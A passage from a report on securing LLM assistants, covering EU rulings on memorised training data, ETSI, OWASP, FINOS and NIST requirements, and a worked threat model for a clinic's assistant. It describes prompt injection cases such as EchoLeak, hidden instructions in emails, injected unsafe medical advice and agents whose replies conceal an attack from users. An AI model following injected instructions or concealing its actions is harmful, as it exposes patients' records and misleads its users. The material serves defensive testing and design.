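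On Hamburg's view, a hospital could send its fine-tuned model to a supplier without sending any personal data, and a patient who wanted their record erased could not demand changes to the weights. On the EDPB's view, if the model is not anonymous, sending it and changing its weights to erase the record would both involve personal data.

Hamburg is right that the weights contain no entry for a particular patient, but its argument concerns how the data looks inside the model. The extraction experiments show that someone with the opening of a record can sometimes get the rest. The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The EDPB's view seems better for a model that has memorised records, while Hamburg's suits one that has learned only general patterns. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a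 position between the two. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so a company must judge for each application whether anyone is likely to use a prompt that brings out personal data.

A company would be unwise to rely on the Hamburg paper, because the EDPB's opinion is later and national regulators have to take the utmost account of it. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, also used the opinion as the starting point for its 2025 *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*.

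### GEMA v OpenAI

In a copyright case in Munich, OpenAI used an argument much like Hamburg's. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, a user could ask ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title and get large parts of them almost verbatim.

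OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns, not texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, it also pointed out that the software picks words partly at random. The Regional Court rejected these arguments on 11 November 2025. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the weights they were. It was enough that the model could generate a recognisable version.

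The evidence amounted to a simple extraction test with the song's title as the prefix. It is strong because training on the lyrics was undisputed and the prompts contained almost none of them. Randomness in the output does not help OpenAI much on the facts, since it makes any one query less likely to reproduce the lyrics but doesn't remove them from the model.

The Munich Regional Court held that the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were both reproductions under copyright law. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows a company to copy works to analyse them. The court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to the training itself (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). It ordered OpenAI to stop, to provide information and to pay damages. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had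 violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

OpenAI has appealed and says the judgment misunderstands how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and it appears to have still been undecided in December 2026.

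### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Its developer, Stability AI, had trained it on millions of pictures, many from the photo agency Getty Images.

Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs before judgment, so the court did not decide whether either infringed its copyright. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty could not show that any copying during training had happened in the UK, partly because Stability had kept limited records. Getty dropped the claim that the model's outputs copied its photographs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question.

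The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported or distributed in the UK. Getty argued that the weights were a transformed version of its photographs, while Stability said that nobody could turn them back into the originals. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports the judge's ruling that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had.

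The court did find that early versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermark in a few pictures, and Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* reports that Getty won a narrow trade mark claim on this basis. The same watermark appears on a great many photographs, so its reproduction fits the experiments in which repeated text was easiest to extract, but is little evidence that the model could reproduce any one photograph.

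The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the "infringing copy" point in December 2025. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026), dated 23 November, still describes the appeal as ongoing, and the court does not seem to have given judgment by early December.

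The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court considered near-verbatim lyrics, while Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs. The London court was also interpreting a different provision, on dealing in infringing copies. A company whose own tests show that its model reproduces a text has little reason to rely on the Getty judgment.

### Later rulings

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won a case over six songs against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy. On that comparison, a model can infringe without reproducing every note or word, so a copyright test that counts only exact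 matches would miss some infringements.

The first generative AI case to reach the EU Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, is mostly about retrieval. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot Gemini copied its articles into answers. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* sets out two factors he would consider. One is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The other is whether the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs to read the article. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

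The Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception would in principle cover training. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) notes that the exception's conditions include lawful access and no opt-out by the rightsholder. His view looks more favourable to developers than the Munich judgments, but it concerns training in general and does not settle whether a text that stays in the model is a further copy. The opinion is not binding. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the Court follows its advisers in most cases and will rule in the coming months. If the Court declines to answer the training questions, the Munich question will remain open at EU level.

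For a team building a retrieval system, the opinion suggests adding a field to the provenance record that shows how the indexer gained access to each outside article, and setting a threshold for how much of an article's wording an answer may repeat.

### Fine-tuning on an organisation's own records

A hospital or a bank usually faces more risk from data protection law than from copyright law, because it wrote most of its records itself. Its files may still include other people's work, such as a journal article that a doctor pasted into a note or a supplier's manual. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that memorises such a text is a copy even before anyone queries it, so keeping the model inside the company might not be a defence. Setting a structural requirement is easier than arguing that defence: "The training file contains no text by outside authors unless the company has recorded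 its right to use it."

The two areas of law also need different leakage tests. Copyright protects a text's wording but not its facts, so a tester looks for long recognisable passages and can start with simple prompts like GEMA's. Data protection law covers the facts however they are worded, so the tester also has to ask directly for facts such as a diagnosis.

A model that fails the anonymity test can still be lawful. An organisation that already holds the records lawfully can treat the model as personal data. It then needs a legal basis for training and using the model, and must restrict access to it and plan for requests to erase a record. Health data is also subject to stricter rules, which the EDPB's opinion doesn't cover. For most organisations, treating the model as personal data is probably safer than claiming anonymity, because that claim has to hold for every record in the training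 set and against attacks that researchers have yet to invent.

The EDPB also expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the model's developer processed personal data unlawfully. This includes checking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The checks should be more detailed for riskier uses.

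## How ETSI, OWASP, FINOS and NIST write the requirements

Developers can take some of their requirements from published catalogues of security requirements for AI systems. Four of these cover some or all of the same three threats: misused tools, poisoned documents and leaked training data. Their principles are largely the same, but they often leave developers to decide how much access or leakage is acceptable.

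### Who writes the catalogues

The committee on securing AI at ETSI, a European standards body, produced *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which is European standard EN 304 223. It began as a voluntary code of practice from the UK government, which intended the code to become the basis of a global standard, as Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December, after a three-month approval procedure with national standards bodies. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. Slovenia published ETSI's text in January. The standard is still voluntary, so it binds only organisations that claim to conform to it or have agreed to do so in a contract.

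OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a checklist that anyone can help to improve. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2. No government approves the AISVS, but a buyer can write its requirements into a contract.

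FINOS is an open-source foundation for the financial industry. *Data Provenance and Source Vetting* sets out control CN03 from FINOS's catalogue for generative AI in cloud services. FINOS still labels it a development version, and it has no legal force.

NIST's text is the least complete. US federal agencies have to use its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for their own systems, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlay project's web page, records that the project took the name COSIS on 20 October 2026, following the executive order on terminology. The page offers a concept paper from August 2025 and *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down.

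NIST plans five volumes: an overview, followed by one each for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. It intended to publish drafts of the first two by June 2026, but its page listed neither in October. It hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, the developer of an assistant or agent has only the outline for predictive AI to borrow from.

### Three threats in four catalogues

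| Catalogue | Tools and permissions | Sources of documents | Leaks of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI | Permissions "only provided as required for functionality", with a risk assessment | A record of the source, date and time for training data | Checks that outputs do not let users "reverse engineer" the training data |
| OWASP | "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" | Main chapter: memory, embeddings and vector databases | Main chapters: training data, model output and adversarial robustness |
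| FINOS | Outside this control | Each source "MUST be explicitly approved and its provenance documented" | The same rule on approved sources |
| NIST (outline) | The "minimum set of access rights for users, services, models, and pipelines" | A provenance control, by title only | Protection against exfiltration; differential privacy, by title only |

Some of the differences are only in vocabulary. ETSI bans the word "must" from its documents and writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, while FINOS writes "MUST" in capitals. The wording in the table contains no numbers.

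### Permissions that the functionality requires

ETSI's rule on permissions is mandatory (a "shall"), but what it allows depends on what the developer wants the system to do. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples for each provision, including a local council's chatbot that handles planning applications and is built on another company's model. If the council decides that the chatbot should approve simple applications, the permission to approve them becomes "required for functionality", and the rule allows it provided someone has assessed the risk.

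The guide suggests asking what would happen if the chatbot used its connections to other systems in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. Suppose the council's chatbot can close a public consultation and issue a decision. If it issues the decision first, the neighbours lose their chance to object. The guide also suggests listing every connection and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do. Either exercise could produce a testable requirement, such as "The planning database refuses any decision from the chatbot's account while a consultation is open."

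Developers also have to manage the risks of functions the system doesn't need, such as image input in a text-only chatbot. ETSI's guide recommends "guardrails or API blocking". Blocking is the stronger choice, because an interface that rejects every image enforces a structural rule.

OWASP intends all its requirements to be testable. For requirement C9.4.3, on agent credentials, a tester could read the schedule and confirm that the credentials changed on the planned dates. But changing them every five years would also count as a defined schedule. As with NIST's tenets on agent identity, the developer has to supply the number. The threat model can help by showing how long a stolen credential would be useful.

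NIST's outline applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving training pipelines and live model services separate identities, each with access only to specific datasets and other resources. However, organisations only have to "consider" separate identities, so an auditor could hardly fail one that had considered them and decided against them.

### From a listed threat to a test

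The FINOS control shows the steps from threat to test most clearly:

1. Threat TH02 is data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training, fine-tuning or embedding data to change the model's behaviour.
2. Control CN03 responds by allowing only data from trusted, approved sources, and only for authorised purposes.
3. Test AR01 applies whenever someone selects data for training or retrieval. The source needs explicit approval and a record of origin.
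4. Test AR02 adds that "Data from unvetted sources MUST NOT be used in production systems."

Both tests apply unchanged at all four FINOS sensitivity levels, including the one for public data. A tester could list every source in a working search index and check each for its approval and record.

The result still depends on what counts as a source. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot retrieved a stranger's email from an employee's mailbox. A company that had approved employees' mailboxes would pass the test if the source is the mailbox, but fail if it is the sender, because nobody had approved the attacker. A developer who adopts CN03 therefore needs a definition of "source" that would have excluded the stranger's email. AR02 needs narrower wording too, since a customer's question is also data from someone the company hasn't vetted.

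ETSI's rules on the origin of data are mainly for investigating attacks after they happen. If a developer learns that someone poisoned a website, the records kept under these rules show whether the training data included pages from it and when the developer collected them. ETSI's standard applies the rules to training data. Its guide extends them to retrieval by telling chatbot developers to log the web address and time for everything they use.

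Such a log doesn't stop anything from entering the collection. It also can't show what a page contained when the developer collected it, so the developer should also keep a copy of the text. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of any model components they share, but does not specify hashes for retrieved documents.

### Memorised training data

ETSI's most direct provision on leaks of training data is only a recommendation, so an organisation could conform without running an extraction test. Some binding provisions help indirectly. Developers must give confidential training data and model weights "proportionate protections". If they offer an API to outside customers, they must also apply controls against attacks through it, such as a query rate limit.

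Another binding ETSI provision may go further by requiring that training data not drawn from public sources exist only in the training and development environments. If a fine-tuned model can recite a private record, installing it on a public server arguably puts training data there too. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics. The committee may have meant only ordinary files, but a buyer could cite the provision when asking a supplier for an extraction test.

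Developers could also miss the problem by following the wrong example in ETSI's guide. For chatbots built on another company's model, the guide recommends testing whether answers reveal the chatbot's prompts or settings. The test for memorised training data appears in a different example, about a company that develops its own LLM. A company that fine-tunes a supplier's model for its chatbot should run both tests. The guide also recommends filters that mask sensitive details in answers, though these don't help if the weights are stolen.

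FINOS also links CN03 to the threat of memorisation (TH03 in its catalogue). Approving sources helps when private records might get into the training data by accident. It helps little when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own patients' records, because the model may still reproduce them even though the hospital has approved the source and documented its origin. Developers therefore still have to check whether a control listed beside a threat would stop the specific attack.

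FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* describes further leaks through embeddings, prompt logs and caches, which all contain information from the original documents. An attacker can sometimes recover this information even from embeddings, which a person can't read directly. A company that restricts access to its documents therefore has to restrict access to the search index and logs too.

NIST's outline recommends testing whether a model reveals its training data, and setting how often to test by how sensitive the data is. It also says organisations should not deploy a model that fails the quality metrics they have set. Memorisation could be one of these metrics, but each organisation would choose its own limit. The outline lists differential privacy only as a possible addition and gives no value for epsilon.

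### Binding duties and recommended details

The ETSI standard often makes a general duty binding but only recommends the details that would make it testable.

| Subject | What the organisation shall do | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Analyse threats and manage the risks, and repeat the threat modelling when settings change | Review the analysis regularly and cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
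| Public training data | Document how it obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses it | Record at least the source and the date and time |
| Confidential training data | Protect it proportionately | Check whether outputs reveal it |
| Choice of controls | Apply controls to the risks it finds, considering cost and its own risk tolerance | Keep monitoring its systems according to its appetite for risk |

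An auditor can therefore reject a company that has no threat analysis, but has weaker grounds for rejecting an analysis that omits membership inference. According to ETSI's guide, even "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. The guide does not cover how to verify that an organisation conforms, which is the subject of a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216.

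The provision on risk tolerance has the greatest effect on how much protection the standard provides. Suppose two companies each fine-tune a model on 50,000 patients' records. Both could conform to the standard even if one accepts a 1 per cent chance that a persistent attacker extracts any given record and the other accepts a one-in-a-million chance. Attackers who made the same effort for every record could extract about 500 from the first model but probably none from the second.

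The company sets its own risk tolerance, but the patients suffer most of the harm from a leak. The EDPB's test for an anonymous model is stricter because it doesn't depend on that tolerance.

In one example from ETSI's guide, an organisation rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal documentation. The low rating is reasonable only if outsiders can't add anything to the documentation, and even a careful company can misjudge that. Many of Copilot's customers probably thought of their mailboxes as internal, even though outsiders can send email to them.

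### Where the threat lists come from

In its guide, ETSI lists the threats it considers most common. For complete lists, it refers readers to OWASP's AI Exchange, NIST's classification of attacks, and ATLAS, the US research organisation MITRE's public database of attacks on AI. FINOS links its control to ATLAS and to Google's security framework. The catalogues therefore share some sources, which makes their agreement on the main threats weaker evidence than agreement among four independent assessments would be. A threat missing from the shared lists could easily be missing from several catalogues.

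NIST describes its method in more detail. It matches the attacks in its own classification to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use. It assumes the organisation has already applied the baseline for moderate-impact systems, where a failure would do serious but not severe harm. A start-up that has not done so could follow the overlay and still lack basic protections.

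The outline gives 11 sample controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the six additions include threat modelling by developers. NIST adds an explanation to each control but doesn't change the wording of any requirement. It partly fills in one blank, which sets how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Scans are due when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or the pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. If the later volumes follow the same pattern, they will explain how existing controls apply to assistants and agents but set few new limits.

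### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, unlike the four catalogues, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protections must also address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

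An extraction attack targets confidentiality, and a prompt injection can alter how a system is used. The article doesn't mention retrieval or tool permissions by name and sets no numerical limits. Cybersecurity measures have to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider has to analyse its own system to show that they are appropriate. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has a guide to these requirements, with separate measures for the level of cybersecurity and for resistance to changes in how a system is used.

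Following EN 304 223 doesn't settle whether a system complies with Article 15. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only if the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard. Being a European standard isn't enough. ETSI cites the Act only as background reading and doesn't map the standard's provisions to Article 15. A provider could use the standard as evidence of good practice, but would still have to explain why its measures are enough for its own system.

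The legal duties may also pass from a supplier to its customer. ETSI notes that an organisation operating a system may count as a provider under the Act if it changes the system. A company that plans to fine-tune a high-risk system it has bought should therefore check whether Article 15 would apply to it directly.

### Fixed baselines and system-specific threat models

A fixed baseline lets a buyer ask two suppliers for evidence on the same requirement. OWASP recommends using its standard this way and citing the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because the numbering may change. A baseline also helps a team remember threats it might have forgotten, especially in a small company without a security specialist.

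The comparison is less useful if the buyer looks only at the total score. A supplier that meets 181 of OWASP's 191 requirements scores 95 per cent, but if one of the ten it fails would have stopped an agent from sending files to strangers, it may be a worse choice than a supplier with a lower score. Two suppliers can also pass the same requirement with very different limits if the requirement doesn't specify a number.

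Teams that follow a baseline can also waste effort on threats their system doesn't face. Detailed rules on agents, for example, are of little use for a chatbot without tools. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* quotes Dimitri van Zantvliet of Dutch Railways, who praises the project's "context-aware approach" for not burdening engineers with "irrelevant checklists". The endorsement is on the project's own page, so it isn't evidence that the approach works better, but his complaint about checklists is reasonable.

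The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recommends a dedicated risk analysis for each AI deployment. The resulting requirements fit the system but are harder to audit. An auditor can test the requirements the team wrote, but would have to repeat much of the analysis to find an attacker the team overlooked. The team may also have a reason to leave out an attacker who would be expensive to stop.

The two approaches work better together, and some of the catalogues already combine them. ETSI's baseline requires a threat analysis, while OWASP leaves risk assessment to other frameworks but tells organisations to choose a level according to their risks. A team can take its list of subjects from a baseline and use its threat model to fill in the details. For the council's planning chatbot, the result might look like this:

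| Baseline | What the council's threat model adds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions that the functionality requires | An applicant could hide instructions in an uploaded plan | The chatbot's account can mark an application as incomplete but cannot approve or refuse it |
| Approved sources only | Applicants and neighbours can submit false documents | The chatbot can search a submitted document only when answering questions about that application |
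| Outputs do not reveal training data | A neighbour may know how someone's objection to an earlier application began | For every objection in the fine-tuning data, 30,000 queries with the first 50 tokens have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing the next 50 |

The council could still disagree with its auditor about the 1 per cent, but the auditor would know what the council had accepted.

The council may also decide that some baseline requirements don't apply. ETSI's guide accepts this where a provision isn't appropriate, for example because of the type of model. The council should record its reason for each omission, and for each attacker it leaves out of the threat model, so the auditor can examine those decisions first. If the council left out the rules on image input because the chatbot accepts only text, the auditor can check this by trying to upload an image.

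## A worked example for a clinic's assistant

An invented clinic has 9,000 patients and 25 staff, 12 of them doctors. It runs an assistant on its own servers, using an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The clinic fine-tuned the model on 20,000 letters from its doctors to patients and specialists, so that drafts match the doctors' style. The assistant retrieves medical guidelines and patients' emails, and has tools to read records, book appointments and send messages. Only staff can use it. A receptionist might select a patient, Mrs Hall, and type "answer her email about her knee and find her an appointment".

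### Assets, attackers and trust boundaries

The clinic wants to protect its patients' records, the letters (which the model's weights may partly contain), the appointment book and the accuracy of its medical advice. It plans for four attackers.

| Attacker | Capabilities | Harm the clinic fears most |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Can email the clinic any text, any number of times | A patient's record goes to the stranger |
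| Patient | Can do the same, and reads the replies | The patient takes an urgent appointment from someone sicker |
| Curious employee | Can query the assistant, and knows how the clinic's letters usually begin | The employee learns a neighbour's diagnosis |
| Thief with a staff password | Can change documents that staff trust | A letter recommends a dangerous dose |

The clinic does not include a burglar who copies the whole records database in its threat model, because its ordinary security plan covers that threat. It writes down this omission.

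Text crosses one trust boundary when it enters the mailbox or the guideline collection, and another when the assistant retrieves it. Staff requests cross a boundary to reach the model, and the model's outputs cross another to reach the tools. There is also a boundary around the file of weights. The developer can enforce rules in code at each of these boundaries, but not inside the model's input, where Mrs Hall's email and the receptionist's request are one sequence of text.

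### Two requirements for tools

The assistant has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so a hidden instruction in an email could make it read any record and send it anywhere. The clinic therefore sets a one-patient rule: "The tools act only for the patient the staff member has selected, and no message leaves until that staff member has approved its final text." A hijacked assistant could then read only Mrs Hall's record and send messages only to the address on her file.

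To test the rule, a tester selects one patient and calls the tools directly, without the model. The tester requests another patient's record, tries an address that is not on file, and changes a message after approval. Every call must fail. Ordinary code makes these decisions the same way each time, so it is enough to try each forbidden call a few times after every software update.

Requiring approval for every routine appointment would tire the staff. For a chatbot that schedules appointments, ETSI's guide suggests letting staff cancel bookings afterwards, because the impact is low to moderate. It reserves review before release for riskier features. The clinic follows this approach and sets a booking threshold: "The assistant may book one routine appointment per session without approval, provided that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks in the agreed test cause a wrong booking." Staff see each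 booking in a daily list.

The tester has to check the appointment book itself, because the assistant's reply may hide the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's reply also concealed it. In one example, an email assistant marked a message about an urgent deadline as read, then gave its user an ordinary summary that omitted the message.

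### The rule of three

The clinic needs to know how many tests would support a claim of "fewer than 1 per cent". Suppose attacks really succeed at a rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

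*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't rule out 1 per cent, or 100 failures in 10,000 attempts.

| Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound | Failures in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 160 |
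| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9% | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 |

Requiring no failures in 300 tests also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 tests supports the same claim and gives that system a 44 per cent chance. The clinic should choose the numbers before testing, because a tester who keeps adding tests until the result looks good no longer has a 95 per cent bound. After fixing a failure, the developer needs new tests, since a system adjusted to pass the old ones will probably pass them.

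The rule is useful for interpreting other people's results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent, the rule would give an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the attack success rate.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which for the clinic means asking how good the attacks were.

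### Attacks that are not independent

The clinic's tester should count distinct methods of attack, because 300 rewordings of one attack are closer to one test than to 300. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may just be the same attack repeated. Dziemian and colleagues collected about 272,000 attempts and removed only exact duplicates, so reworded copies stayed in. They also found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios.

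Repeating a scenario also adds little. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of a coding agent in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attack. A researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. Treating the 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a more defensible bound of 4.2 per cent, but this is still far below the researcher's success rate.

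A larger test wouldn't have closed that gap, because the rule of three assumes that future attacks come from the same pool as the tests. An adaptive attacker looks for whatever the tests left out, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had reported attack success rates near zero.

The result also depends on the setting in which it was measured. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the figure reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. The clinic can't rely on a published score for its base model, because it has fine-tuned the model and connected it to different tools.

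Repeated attacks can also succeed less often than the formula predicts when attempts are not independent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1 per cent for a single attempt and 20 per cent within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate within 15 would be about 38 per cent. It was lower probably because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. A tester who wants to know the risk from 15 emails should therefore send 15 emails in each scenario instead of extrapolating from one.

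### Actions that need a structural rule

One way to decide which actions can rely on a pass rate is to suppose that every attack succeeds. If the assistant made a wrong routine booking every time, reception would notice within a day, cancel the bookings and switch the feature off. The clinic can tolerate that, so a pass-rate threshold is enough for routine bookings. But the clinic could not recall a record sent to a stranger, however many tests the assistant had passed.

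The clinic therefore uses structural rules for reading records and sending messages. The booking function also has no access to urgent slots and can't cancel appointments, because a patient who loses a cancer check-up may not find out for months. Only a member of staff can mark an email as dealt with, for the same reason. Only routine bookings depend on a pass rate.

These rules matter more because the clinic chose an open-weight model to keep its letters in the building. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open models were generally more vulnerable in tests by the company Gray Swan. The rate at which models were compromised within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. The one-patient rule does not depend on how well the model resists attack.

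### Who can write to each source

The assistant's sources have different writers, so the clinic decides what each source may influence.

| Source | Who can write to it | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | The publisher, with a senior doctor approving each version | Medical advice in drafts |
| Clinic procedures | Staff, with a second person's approval | Opening hours, types of appointment and other practical details |
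| A patient's record | Clinic staff, though it includes letters from elsewhere | Drafts about that patient |
| A patient's emails | The patient, or anyone using the patient's email account | A summary for staff, the wording of a reply, and a preferred appointment time |
| Emails from unknown senders | Anyone | Nothing, because staff read them outside the assistant |

Medical advice needs the strictest separation. Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025). Injected text led the models to recommend unsafe treatments in 94.4 per cent of trials, including drugs dangerous in pregnancy, such as thalidomide. Newer models may resist injection better, but the clinic doesn't want a patient's safety to depend on it.

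The guideline rule reads: "A session that writes medical advice receives only approved guidelines and the doctor's question." The tester puts a made-up phrase in a patient's email and confirms that it never appears in the input of such a session. They also change one word of an approved guideline and confirm that the indexer rejects the file. The rule takes doctors some time because they must type the medical question themselves instead of letting the assistant take it from the email.

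The clinic also sets a rule for email: "Without staff approval, nothing from a patient's email reaches a tool except a preferred date and time for that patient." As in the test for CaMeL, someone replaces the model that reads emails with a program that returns an outside address or another patient's name, and confirms that the tools reject both. The rule also reduces what the booking tests have to cover, because an attacker can now do little with an email except cause a booking at the wrong time.

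### One letter in a million queries

The curious employee is the main threat to the letters in the model's weights. The clinic limits each account to 200 queries a day and reviews the logs every 50 working days, so an employee can make 10,000 queries between reviews. The clinic accepts a 1 per cent chance that such an employee extracts a given letter.

By the extraction formula, the chance per query must then be about 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Spreading the queries over many letters doesn't help the employee, because 10,000 chances of one in a million add up to no more than 1 per cent.

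To confirm this by sampling, a tester would need about three million clean queries, by the rule of three. At one query a second, that takes 35 days for a single passage. The tester can instead calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities for a chosen prompt, as Hayes and colleagues showed. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes software for this calculation. The tester must use the product's sampling settings, because a setting that discards unlikely words makes the remaining ones more probable.

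A diagnosis is rarely in the first lines of a letter, so the test has to cover the whole text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this for entire books by testing overlapping 50-token passages, prompting the model with the 50 tokens before each one. The clinic uses the same method in its threshold for letters: "For every 50-token passage in every letter, the model's probability of generating the passage when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens is at most one in a million, unless the passage is standard text."

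The exception covers phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact us". To identify them, the clinic keeps 1,000 letters out of the training data and tests them in the same way. If the model predicts a passage no better than similar passages in the unseen letters, the passage is probably routine wording. This comparison matters for short passages. When Cooper and colleagues gave their model ten tokens to complete, it reproduced 7.5 per cent of training passages but also about 1.8 per cent of unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks were not evidence of memorisation.

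The unseen letters must concern different patients from the training letters. Otherwise the model may have seen much of their content in training, which would make memorised text look like routine wording. Someone should also read the passages that the test excludes as routine, because a common phrase can still reveal something private about a patient.

The threshold depends on the number of queries, so the clinic adds a requirement: "Each account can make at most 200 queries a day, and only the serving software can read the weights." The tester confirms that an account's 201st query in a day fails and that an ordinary administrator's account can't open the weights file.

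### Leaks the calculation misses

A low probability applies only to the prompt the tester used. Cooper and colleagues stress that a low score isn't evidence that the model has forgotten a text, since another prompt might make the model output it. For example, an employee could begin with the patient's name and occupation, worded in a way that no letter uses. The clinic can test a few such prompts for each letter, but not every prompt an employee might think of.

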